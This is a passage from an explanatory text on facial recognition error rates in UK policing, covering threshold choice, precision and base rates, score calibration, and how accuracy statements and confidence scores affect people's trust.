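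Ratios are also a poor guide to harm. At a threshold of 0.70, the FPIR was 71.6 percent for Black women and 14.9 percent for white women, a ratio of about five. This threshold produces seven times as many false positives for Black women as 0.80 does, yet it would seem much fairer to someone comparing only the ratios. A deployer should publish the rates themselves.

The people at risk of a false match are those in the database, and most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. NPL therefore estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women account for about 1 percent of arrests in these six groups, but they were 9 percent of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men account for 69 percent of the arrests and were 29 percent of the top false candidates.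 NPL also found that the mix of people whom police search for can affect the candidate lists more than the algorithm's bias does. The real database has a different mix of people from the test gallery, which would also change the figures.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) used the same photographs to test the algorithm the Home Office had chosen as a replacement. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981, the algorithm found everyone in the gallery and returned no false positives, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

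Differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm found 95.3 percent of Black men and 90.2 percent of Black women. At a threshold of 2010, the FPIR was 8.2 percent for people in their twenties and 2.8 percent for those over 41. The Home Office wrote in its summary that police can use the new algorithm at settings where results don't differ significantly between groups. That is more accurate than its spokesperson's statement to Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias".

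The perfect range is also likely to shrink in use. It runs from the highest score of any false match in the test to the lowest score of any true one, and with more people, some false matches would score higher and some true ones lower. NPL warns that the threshold may also need adjusting for images of different quality. By the rule of three, a test of about 3,900 searches with no false positives is still consistent with an FPIR of up to 0.08 percent. If false positives grew in proportion to the size of the gallery, that rate would rise to about 8 percent as the gallery went from 180,000 images to 19 million. This is not a prediction, but it shows that a clean result on the smaller gallery guarantees little about the national database.

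In the Corsight test, NPL judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 with a watchlist of 18,000, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With only seven false alerts, a significant difference was very unlikely, as NPL acknowledged. For Black women, the observed rate scaled to that watchlist was about one false alert in 1,200 walks. This was barely within the College of Policing's limit, and the margin of error extended well beyond it. It would have been fairer to conclude that the test was too small to show whether the system was equitable.

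At a threshold of 50, there were enough false alerts to establish a difference. With a watchlist of 18,000, Black women would set off a false alert about once in every 375 walks, which is over the limit. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate would be about one in 3,700, which is within it. A force could therefore pass the test with a short watchlist and later fail it by adding names, without changing the software or the threshold.

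### Choosing a threshold

Once both error rates are known, the choice of threshold depends on how the deployer weighs the harms. Two of the five thresholds in the database test show how this works if police run 10,000 searches, half of them for people in the gallery. At 0.80, they miss 50 people and get false candidates in 135 searches. At 0.85, they miss 130 people and get false candidates in 10 searches. The higher threshold prevents 125 false results but adds 80 misses, so it is the better choice unless a miss does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a false result.

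Raising the threshold further, to 0.90, would remove the last 10 false results but add 275 misses. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 would avoid 25 misses but add 520 false results, which is worthwhile only if a miss is about 20 times as harmful as a false result. That may be true in a murder investigation with a trained reviewer, but it seems unlikely in a search for a shoplifter. A police force can set a different threshold for each.

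The best threshold also depends on the share of searches that are for people in the gallery. If only one search in ten has a true match, there will be more false positives and fewer misses, so the best threshold will be higher.

The threshold that performs best in one test will usually do a little worse in the next, because part of its advantage was luck. A deployer can guard against this by choosing the threshold with half of the volunteers and measuring the error rates again with the other half. It should then check those rates for each group and record who may change the threshold. In the UK, police can lower it without asking a judge. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* notes that NPL recommends 0.64 for live recognition and the Home Office has adopted it, but that a parliamentary briefing in April gave 0.6 as the threshold in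 some police systems.

### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the national database software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. The council reversed its decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" and that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit".

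Wilding and Boffey say the reversal came the month after the order. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate, says the council told chief constables in November 2024 about the increase and lowered the threshold again later that month.

The forces' concern was reasonable. They run about 25,000 searches a month, so a fall of 42 percentage points means some 10,000 fewer searches with a candidate to follow up. But the figure includes both right and wrong matches, and a search that returns only wrong faces gives police no useful lead. To show how much the higher threshold harmed investigations, forces would have needed to know how many of the lost candidates were the right person. They could have found out by rerunning searches at both settings for a few hundred cases in which other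 evidence had established the offender's identity.

NPL's results suggest that the loss of true matches would be modest with good photographs, since the system found 92 percent of people even at a threshold of 0.90. The loss could be much greater with grainy footage. Neither side has published the evidence needed to settle the question.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told her office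 about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The Home Office answers that trained staff review every candidate before anyone acts. NPL tested only the software, so its results can't confirm that this review corrects the bias. The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But according to the department's summary, the software finds a true match in over 99 percent of searches at the police's setting. In NPL's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the large differences in false positives appear.

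The replacement algorithm was still not in use in November 2026. The Home Office had planned to begin operational tests early that year, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that it now intends to make the algorithm available to forces in 2027. Responding to the inspectorate's report, Big Brother Watch objected that police were still using the old algorithm "at biased settings".

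### Counting the people the system missed

Field records include false alerts but not the people on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed, so police cannot tell from these records how many people the system missed. In Essex, the system produced 173 correct alerts. If it recognises 89 percent of the people on the watchlist, as in NPL's test, it missed about 21. If it recognises 50.7 percent, as in the Cambridge test, it missed about 168.

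Ordinary field records don't show how many people on the watchlist passed the camera, but testers can count the passes of planted subjects, such as the police staff on a Blue Watchlist. For the video that NPL used, organisers sent the 401 volunteers through the crowds at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff. Each volunteer wore a barcode badge, which staff scanned for every walk. Dividing the number of correct alerts by the number of scans gave the share of people the system recognised.

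A force that tests the system with its own staff will get a more realistic figure if their watchlist photographs are a few years old and they dress for the weather. Fifty people walking past once each provide more information than five people walking past ten times each, because repeated results from one person reveal little about anyone else, as with the woman who triggered five false alerts.

Another method is to check a random sample of the cases the system passed over. This suits systems that keep their data, such as those that read medical scans. Suppose software marks 60 real tumours in a year and clears 10,000 scans. Radiologists reread 500 of the cleared scans and find a tumour in two of them, or 0.4 percent, which suggests about 40 missed tumours in all 10,000. The software has therefore found about 60 of 100 tumours, though only those 60 appear in its records.

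Because the estimate rests on only two tumours, the true total of misses could be anywhere from about 5 to 145. A hospital can narrow the range by sampling more heavily among scans that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, as long as it gives each of those scans less weight in the final estimate. Sampling is of little use for a live police camera, because wanted people are so rare in a crowd that a random sample would contain almost none, and the police delete the faces that set off no alert.

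### When to repeat the test

A test result is out of date once the software, the cameras, the gallery or the people in front of the cameras change. Updates usually reduce errors, but they can also change the scale of the scores, so the old threshold has a different effect. The database software that NPL tested dates from 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec has since replaced the part that finds faces in an image. It also reports that Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, its worst group in NIST's tests, fell from 1.9 percent with its 2018 algorithm to 0.5 percent with its 2024 algorithm. These changes did not help police who still had the old version, but NPL's figures would be out of date for anyone using the new one.

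Between full tests, a deployer can watch for drift, a gradual change in performance, by tracking the number of alerts, their average score and the share that operators reject. If a camera produces two false alerts in an average month, it will produce three or more by chance in about one month out of three. Seven or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month out of 200, and would be a good reason to look for a dirty lens or a badly labelled batch of watchlist photographs. A fall in alerts is harder to interpret, because there may be fewer wanted people about or the system may be missing more of them. The deployer can tell which by sending the planted subjects through again.

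This kind of monitoring depends on somebody keeping and checking the records. British police forces are supposed to audit 1 percent of their searches of the national database. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports the inspectorate's finding that two forces had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 sent incomplete information or none.

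## Working out how likely a single result is to be right

Error rates describe performance over thousands of results, but an officer who receives an alert wants to know whether that one alert is correct. The most useful figure here is precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Precision depends on the system's two error rates and on the base rate, which in this case is the proportion of people passing the camera who are wanted.

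### From counts to Bayes' rule

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera. The system recognises 90 percent of those on the watchlist and raises a false alert for one in every 1,000 of the others. In the table below, only the number of watchlisted people in the crowd changes.

| Wanted people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
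| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The software is equally good in all three rows, but the share of alerts an officer can expect to be right falls from nine in ten in the first crowd to almost none in the last.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the true recognition rate and *f* the share of people not on the watchlist who set off an alert, then

precision = *bt* / [ *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f* ]

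The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds that an alert is right = [ *b* / (1 − *b*) ] × [ *t* / *f* ]

In the middle row, the odds that a passer-by is wanted are 1 to 999 before any alert. The second bracket is 0.9 divided by 0.001, or 900, so an alert raises the odds to about 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47 percent. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strong the evidence is. A ratio of 900 is strong evidence, but an alert can still be more likely wrong than right if the person was very unlikely to be wanted in the first place.

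Weapon detection in schools is an extreme case. A district might have 100 schools, each with a camera system that raises two false alarms a year, and somebody might bring a gun into one of the schools once in ten years. Even if the cameras never missed a gun, only one alarm in about 2,000 would be real.

### The same false alert rate with opposite results

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers the year from September 2024, when the force scanned more than three million faces and had ten false alerts. It gives the false alert rate as 0.0003 percent. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that there were 2,077 alerts in all, so 0.48 percent of the alerts were wrong. Both percentages are correct, but the second is about 1,500 times as large because it is the ten errors divided by the number of alerts instead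 of the number of faces scanned.

Even police forces confuse the share of alerts that are wrong with the share of scanned faces that wrongly trigger an alert. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, told the public that in the Metropolitan Police's experience "approximately 1 in 230,000 recognitions" was incorrect. The Metropolitan Police had only about 2,000 alerts in a year, so the figure makes sense only as a share of the faces scanned.

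British Transport Police ran their own trial at London stations from February to July 2026. The cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments and raised one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, citing information obtained by Liberty Investigates. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) had put the count in June at over 330,000 faces, with the same false alert and no correct one.

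The trial's false alert rate was about one in 500,000 faces, lower than the Metropolitan Police's rate of about one in 300,000. Yet 99.5 percent of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were correct, and none of the trial's were.

A pilot in Croydon makes the contrast clearer because it was about the same size. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports the Metropolitan Police's claim that cameras on lampposts scanned almost half a million people there with just one false alert. The force's own *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests. Statewatch cautions that nobody outside the force can verify that there was only one false alert, because the full evaluation is unpublished. The force's 2026 deployment log also shows one false alert in Croydon between January and March, but the pilot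 began in October 2025, so the log doesn't cover its first months.

The software is unlikely to explain the difference, because both forces used a threshold of 0.64 in 2026 and British Transport Police chose an NEC algorithm that the Metropolitan Police had already paid the National Physical Laboratory to test. But the watchlists were very different. The Metropolitan Police's lists mostly had between 17,000 and 18,700 entries, while British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* says that the force's lists typically contain from several hundred to a few thousand people. British Transport Police also limited its lists to people of interest to itself, so a robber wanted only by the Metropolitan Police could have walked through Euston without causing an alert.

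A British Transport Police spokesperson told Biometric Update that the force had deliberately started with a limited watchlist while it put safeguards in place. That is a reasonable way to start, but it also lowers the base rate, so any alert is less likely to be right. The trial's record can't show whether wanted people were absent or the system missed them.

One false alert also doesn't show that the next alert at a station will be wrong. If 90 percent of alerts there were correct in the long run, the first would still be false one time in ten. The lack of correct alerts among 500,000 faces is much better evidence. By the rule of three, correct alerts at the stations probably occurred less than once in about 167,000 faces, compared with once in about 1,500 for the Metropolitan Police. If false alerts occurred at the Metropolitan Police's rate, at most about two thirds of station alerts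 would be right.

A low false alert rate therefore doesn't guarantee high precision. If the Metropolitan Police had produced one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, the most the College of Policing's guideline allows, they would have had more than 3,000 false alerts alongside their 2,067 correct ones, and about 60 percent of alerts would have been wrong. Their actual false alert rate was more than 300 times lower. In 2020, however, 87.5 percent of the force's alerts were false, according to South West Londoner, a local news site.

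### How far to trust the 99.5 percent

The police decide which of their alerts were correct. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment up to mid-October, contains about 2,900 alerts. The force classes 17 (0.6 percent) as false. It classes about 50 more as true but unconfirmed, presumably because officers never established who those people were. If all of those were false, the error rate would be 2.3 percent, which is nearly four times as high but still good.

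Some entries in the log don't add up. For Catford on 10 September, it lists 13 alerts in total, but 13 true alerts and one false one. For Bromley on 29 September, it lists seven alerts and four arrests, but no true or false alerts. These errors are too few to change the overall results, though they could matter to someone studying a single site.

Results from one site are hard to interpret. In Harlesden, one of nine alerts on 9 April was false, listed in the log as a false alert rate of 0.016 percent, and so was one of six on 26 June. In total, two of Harlesden's 17 alerts this year were wrong, or 12 percent. The log covers dozens of places, so there is a fair chance that one of them would look this bad through luck. The figure would be alarming if somebody had singled out Harlesden in advance.

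The number of alerts per face is more useful to an officer because it is based on far more data. Over the year, Lewisham had one alert for every 900 faces and Leicester Square had one for every 6,200. Neither place had a false alert. If the system wrongly flags one face in 300,000 at both, about 0.3 percent of alerts will be false in Lewisham and about 2 percent in Leicester Square, where tourists and theatregoers lower the share of people who are on the watchlist.

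Precision can also differ between groups of people. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, at least eight of the ten people flagged would be black by chance about one time in 18. If 30 percent were black, this would happen about one time in 600. The force would also need to count its correct alerts by ethnicity to estimate precision for black passers-by.

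The 2,067 correct alerts led to only 962 arrests, partly because watchlists include people whom officers want to check for compliance with court orders. The number of arrests is therefore a poor substitute for the number of correct alerts. In Western Australia, according to Biometric Update, a trial using the same NEC algorithm produced 209 alerts, with 79 arrests in its first three months. Without a count of the correct alerts, the trial's precision could be anything from mediocre to nearly perfect.

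### Adding what the officer learns

An officer can update the odds as new evidence appears. Based on the Metropolitan Police's record, the odds that an alert is right are about 207 to 1. Suppose the person then produces several identity documents in another name. Almost anyone wrongly flagged could do this, but perhaps only one wanted person in 1,000 could. The documents therefore divide the odds by about 1,000, to 0.2 to 1, which is a 17 percent chance that the alert was right. If one wanted person in 100 carried convincing false papers, the chance would be 67 percent. In either case, the officer should be much less sure than before.

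In February 2024, a camera near London Bridge wrongly identified Shaun Thompson. South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, even though he showed them multiple identity documents.

Multiplying the odds works only if the new evidence is independent of the old. A second officer who looks at the same two pictures and agrees they look alike adds little evidence, since the same likeness triggered the alert.

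### When the culprit is not in the gallery

A search after a crime usually returns candidates even if the culprit is not in the gallery. In that case, the top candidate is someone innocent of the crime.

Without a threshold, the chance that the top candidate is the culprit therefore cannot exceed the chance that the culprit is in the gallery. This limit matters even when software almost always ranks the right portrait first, as the national database software did in the National Physical Laboratory's tests. The table uses those results and, for comparison, the same software's error rates at a threshold of 0.80.

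| Share of searches in which the culprit is in the gallery | Top candidate correct, no threshold | Match correct, threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 99% |
| 40% | 40% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |

If only 40 percent of culprits are in the gallery, an algorithm with no threshold returns the wrong person in 60 percent of searches, even if it ranks faces almost perfectly. A threshold helps because it lets the software return nothing. The candidate list in Microsoft's face service, for example, contains only faces that score above the threshold, so it can be empty.

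The right-hand column is optimistic for police work, where the gallery is far larger than in the test. A larger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but if the culprit is absent, it is also more likely to contain a close lookalike. Suppose scores follow the bell-curve model, centred on 0 for different people and on 6 for the same person. In a gallery of 1,000 strangers, the highest score will typically be about 3.1, far below a normal true match. Among 19 million strangers, it will be about 5.3, and roughly a quarter of true matches score lower than that.

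The software picks the top result from millions of faces because it resembles the culprit's, so a striking lookalike would top the list even if the culprit had never been photographed. The resemblance therefore doesn't confirm the match, though an investigator may take it as confirmation. To judge the top result, the investigator has to estimate how likely the culprit was to be in the gallery. That is more likely for a burglary that resembles the work of known local offenders than for a crime by someone who may have been visiting from abroad.

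### Why a score is not a probability

The BBC correspondent's alert in Walthamstow had a similarity score of 0.7. If it was typical of the Metropolitan Police's alerts, it had a more than 99 percent chance of being right. An alert with the same score at a railway station, where faces were checked against a short watchlist, could have been much less reliable.

Calling a score "confidence" encourages people to read it as a probability. Microsoft calls its score a "recognition confidence score", and British Transport Police describe 0.64 as a "confidence threshold". Misreading a score this way has serious consequences when an investigator treats a "93 percent match" as grounds for an arrest, as police in the United States have done.

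Part of the problem is that developers can choose any scale for their scores. If a developer squared every score between 0 and 1, a 0.9 would become 0.81, but the system would rank the faces in the same order and make the same decisions at the equivalent threshold. There is therefore no more reason to read 0.9 as the probability that the result is right than to read 0.81 that way.

Even with an ideal scale, two pictures alone can't give the probability that they show the same person, because that probability also depends on the base rate, the share of all pairs that show the same person. In the simple model where scores for different people centre on 0 and scores for the same person centre on 4, the likelihood ratio at a score of *s* is e^(4*s* − 8), so a score of 3 multiplies the odds by about 55. A match at that score is right 98 percent of the time if half of all pairs show the same person,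 but only 5 percent of the time if one pair in 1,000 does.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A deployer can convert scores into probabilities with a set of past results whose correct answers it knows from another source. The simplest method is to group the results into bands and count. Suppose a deployer has 1,000 such results:

| Score | Results | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
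| 0.60–0.69 | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| 0.90–1.00 | 100 | 99 | 99% |

A new result with a score of 0.74 gets a 70 percent probability of being right. The method requires no assumptions about how scores relate to accuracy, but it needs plenty of data. If the top band has one error in 100 results, its true error rate could still be 5 percent. The method also gives scores of 0.70 and 0.79 the same probability, although a result with a score of 0.79 is probably more reliable.

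Logistic scaling replaces the bands with a smooth curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *c*))

A computer finds the values of *a* and *c* that best fit the known results. In the bell-curve model with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, *a* is 4 and *c* is −8. The method is also called Platt scaling, after John Platt, who proposed it in 1999 for an earlier kind of classifier. It needs less data than a table, but its estimates will be wrong if the real relationship has a different shape.

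Temperature scaling is for classifiers that choose among several categories. The network first gives each category a raw number, then converts these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a program that identifies plants gives cow parsley a 4, hemlock a 2 and wild carrot a 0. The usual conversion raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, which makes cow parsley 87 percent likely and hemlock 12 percent. Temperature scaling first divides the raw numbers by a constant, the temperature, chosen to fit the known results. At a temperature of 2, cow parsley falls to 67 percent and hemlock rises to 24 percent. The program still names cow parsley, but the new percentages give a much clearer warning that the plant could be hemlock, which is poisonous.

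Neural networks became more accurate in the 2010s, but many also became overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small network of a 1990s design with a much deeper modern one on pictures from 100 categories. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was higher than its accuracy. The researchers attributed this to training, which rewards a network for assigning a higher probability to the correct label even after it classifies nearly every training picture correctly. The network can therefore keep improving its training results by becoming more confident, but the extra confidence isn't justified on new pictures. For one deep network, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 16 percentage points to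 about one.

Large models are not always overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer and colleagues found that some of the newest and most accurate image classifiers were also among the best calibrated. General-purpose models can lose good calibration during development. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the final training that made it a better assistant, but much less closely afterwards. A deployer therefore has to test the calibration of the version it will use.

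### When the conversion stops working

A conversion fitted in one place can be badly wrong in another. Suppose a hospital calibrates tumour-detection software in a specialist clinic where half the patients have cancer, and the software gives a scan an 80 percent probability of cancer. The scan has raised the odds from even to 4 to 1, multiplying them by four. In a screening programme where one person in 200 has cancer, the same multiplier raises the odds from 1 to 199 to only 4 to 199, a probability of about 2 percent. A doctor there who relied on the clinic's figure would overestimate the risk fortyfold.

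If only the base rate has changed, the deployer can correct the conversion without collecting new scans. It divides the odds by the old prior odds and multiplies them by the new ones, which in logistic scaling means changing *c* but not *a*. To do this, the deployer needs the new base rate, which police seldom know for a street or a railway station. The correction also assumes that tumours look the same in both groups. Screening may find smaller and fainter tumours than the clinic does, and the scores for tumours will then be distributed differently.

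Poor image quality causes the same problem. Suppose a dirty lens makes pictures of different people look more alike and pictures of the same person less alike, so that the curves in the bell-curve model move from 0 and 4 to 1 and 3. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, a match with a score of 3 used to be wrong 1.8 percent of the time and is now wrong 12 percent. Adjusting for the base rate won't help, because the base rate hasn't changed. The deployer needs to either clean the lens or collect new results with known answers from the dirty one.

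Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this problem on real classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They fitted temperature scaling to clean images, then added increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage. Calibration grew steadily worse, so a program's confidence could be accurate on good images and too high on bad ones. Calibrating separately for sharp and blurred images reduces the problem if there are enough images of each kind with known answers.

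Police forces with very accurate systems may have too few errors to estimate how often alerts are wrong at each score and level of image quality. The Metropolitan Police log gives the threshold for each deployment but not the score of each alert. Even with the scores, dividing the 17 false alerts among four score bands and two levels of image quality would leave an average of about two per group. A force could get more errors to study by running the software on recorded test footage at a lower threshold, but it would then have to correct for the differences between the volunteers in the footage and the crowd on the street.

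## Telling users what errors to expect

If a deployer has too few past errors to turn the system's scores into probabilities, it can still tell operators how often the system is wrong, in which direction, and under what conditions. Advertised accuracy figures usually omit most of this.

### From "99 percent accurate" to a usable statement

For a face search, "99 percent accurate" can mean at least three things: the software finds 99 of every 100 people who are in the gallery, 99 of every 100 matches it reports are correct, or it handles 99 of every 100 searches correctly, including those that rightly return nobody. An investigator looking at a match needs the second figure and will probably assume that the claim refers to it. But the Home Office's figure of over 99 percent for the Police National Database software measures only how often it finds people who are in the gallery.

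The National Physical Laboratory's results at a threshold of 0.80 allow a much more useful statement. This one assumes, for illustration, that the person is in the database in 400 of every 1,000 searches:

> Out of 1,000 searches, about 412 will return a match, of which about 396 will be the right person and 16 the wrong one. The software will also miss about 4 people who are in the database. Wrong matches are more common for some groups. When the person is not in the database, about 99 of 1,000 searches for Black women will return a wrong match, compared with 53 for Asian men and 1 for white women. These figures apply to version 5.5 at a threshold of 0.80. They come from a test published in December 2025, which used sharp photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images. Blurred footage and the full database are likely to produce more errors. Users should treat a match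 as a lead and look for evidence that does not come from the photograph before acting on it. If the match proves wrong, they should stop using it, correct any record that relies on it and report the error to the system's manager.

An investigator who reads the first paragraph learns that about one match in 26 is wrong. With only the 99 percent figure, they might have guessed one in 100.

Each count needs a denominator. The 16 wrong matches are out of 1,000 searches of all kinds, while the 99 for Black women are out of 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database. Without the denominators, a reader could easily conclude that 99 of every 1,000 matches to Black women are wrong.

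The force should replace the assumed 400 with its own estimate. If it doesn't know the share, it can print one version for a high share and one for a low share.

The threshold has to be included because the other numbers depend on it. Lowering it to 0.75 would increase the number of wrong matches from 16 to about 79. Readers can use the version and date to check whether the test still applies to the software in use.

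Warnings about errors are most useful when they describe conditions that operators can recognise. An investigator can see that a picture is blurred, but can't judge whether it is "unlike the training data" without having seen that data. A clinic that uses AI transcription can tell its doctors that invented phrases are most likely where a recording falls silent, so that they can replay those parts.

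An officer who has just received an alert has no time to read four paragraphs. Training should cover the full statement, and the handset should show a line or two about the errors that matter most at that site.

### What Microsoft leaves the deployer to find out

Microsoft publishes a transparency note for Face, a service that lets other companies add face detection and matching to their own software. The note warns that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that two faces match.

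The warning is correct, but it only rules out one interpretation of the score. The note gives no error rates, so customers can't learn from it how often a match at 0.9 is wrong, or how many false matches to expect at a given threshold. Microsoft can't know a customer's cameras, gallery or base rate, and customers would have to treat any figures it gave as cautiously as a benchmark score. It could still publish both error rates at several thresholds for a set of photographs it describes, as the National Physical Laboratory does for police software.

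Microsoft also advises customers to avoid uses where neither a human in the loop nor a secondary verification method is available. It explains that a fallback helps prevent harm from false negatives, such as the denial of an essential service. For example, if a camera fails to recognise an employee, she can use her entry card. The card doesn't help with false positives, because a stranger the camera has let in has no need to show one. To catch him, the deployer would have to require both a face match and a card, or have somebody check the people the system accepts.

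Several of the note's warnings describe conditions in which the software may fail. Microsoft has not tested Face heavily on people under 18 or over 65, and it recommends that schools and facilities for older adults evaluate the error rates thoroughly. It also warns that lighting and weather in public spaces significantly affect performance. A head teacher can learn from these warnings that a test is necessary, but the school still has to find the pupils, collect the photographs and run the test.

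Microsoft's *Guidance for integration and responsible use of Face* advises deployers to test the service with real-life conditions and data, train the people who judge its results, and give users a way to report problems. For buildings that use face recognition at the door, it recommends regular training for guards and receptionists and suggests using material from the transparency note. A receptionist trained only from the note would know that the system can fail but not how often. The talking points Microsoft recommends for these staff cover what data the system stores, for how long, and who can access it.

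The guidance also recommends interviewing 10 to 20 affected people to check whether they understand a consent notice. A deployer could test an error statement the same way, by showing it to a few operators and asking how many of the next 100 matches they expect to be wrong. If their answers range from 1 to 40, the statement needs rewriting.

### What people do with accuracy figures and confidence scores

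Even a clear statement may not change what people do. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments in which laypeople made predictions and could revise them to match a model's. They varied the model's claimed accuracy and the accuracy participants saw in practice, and measured how often people switched to the model's prediction and how much they said they trusted it. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the claimed accuracy depended on the accuracy people observed.

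A confidence score for each prediction might help users see which predictions to doubt, which an overall accuracy figure can't do. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing these scores helped people match their trust to the model's performance but was not enough to improve their decisions.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) give one possible reason in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, which is that the person must know something the model doesn't. An officer who sees a low score on a blurred face has reason to be careful, but if the officer can't recognise the face either, the warning doesn't improve the identification. It can improve the decision only if the officer is free to leave the face unidentified or has another source to consult.

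Other experiments found less benefit from confidence scores. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that the scores had little effect on people's trust in a model, while its stated and observed accuracy had more. This may not contradict the result from Zhang and colleagues, since a low score can make someone doubt one prediction without changing their opinion of the model. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which Barbosa and colleagues used ambiguous photographs of animals. Showing the probability of each category did not significantly improve how appropriately people trusted the classifier, and sometimes made them more sceptical.

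Poor calibration of the scores could have explained such weak results, so Nizri and colleagues tested whether better calibration would help. They showed 150 people 20 rain forecasts each, asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and told them after each forecast whether it had rained. One group of 30 saw the original forecasts, whose probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average. Another group saw calibrated forecasts, which were off by less than one point. The two groups reported similar trust in the system and followed the forecasts about equally closely in their decisions. A second experiment, in which 175 people decided whether to approve loans, had similar results.

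Calibration may still be useful. The forecasts were right about 80 percent of the time, and over 20 forecasts chance alone typically moves that figure up or down by about 9 percentage points, so participants could hardly have noticed the difference. Correct probabilities are more useful to someone who receives thousands of results or uses the probabilities in a calculation.

Nizri and colleagues also tried adjusting the calibrated probabilities using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risky choices. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to 90 percent as though it were 80, the system can show 90 when the calibrated probability is 80. With this change, decisions followed the forecasts more closely in both experiments, though people still did not report more trust.

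But following a forecast more closely doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, because people then also follow it more closely when it is wrong. The strongest argument for exaggeration comes from another study that Nizri and colleagues cite, in which Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that people made more accurate final decisions when a model overstated its confidence. This presumably works best where people tend to reject advice that is better than their own judgment. Exaggeration would be a bad idea for police alerts. If a handset displayed 90 percent for alerts that were right 80 percent of the time, officers would stop the wrong person twice as often as the display implied, and any calculation they based on the displayed figure would be wrong.

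### Warnings given in advance

Another approach is to show people how a system fails before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK and a program that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each participant rated the program's results on 15 pictures. Each picture came with a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the program, and a map of the areas that most influenced the result.

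One group saw no examples of the program's results before starting. A second group saw confident results, a third saw unsure results, and a fourth saw one of each. The last group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the result, even though the skin was the same.

The warning about altered pictures slightly affected how closely people's ratings of individual results matched the program's performance, mainly compared with the group that saw no examples. This effect appeared with only some of the six performance measures the researchers used. The warning made no reliable difference to scores on a general trust questionnaire after the researchers accounted for how trusting people already were. Whether the examples showed the program at its most or least confident also made no difference.

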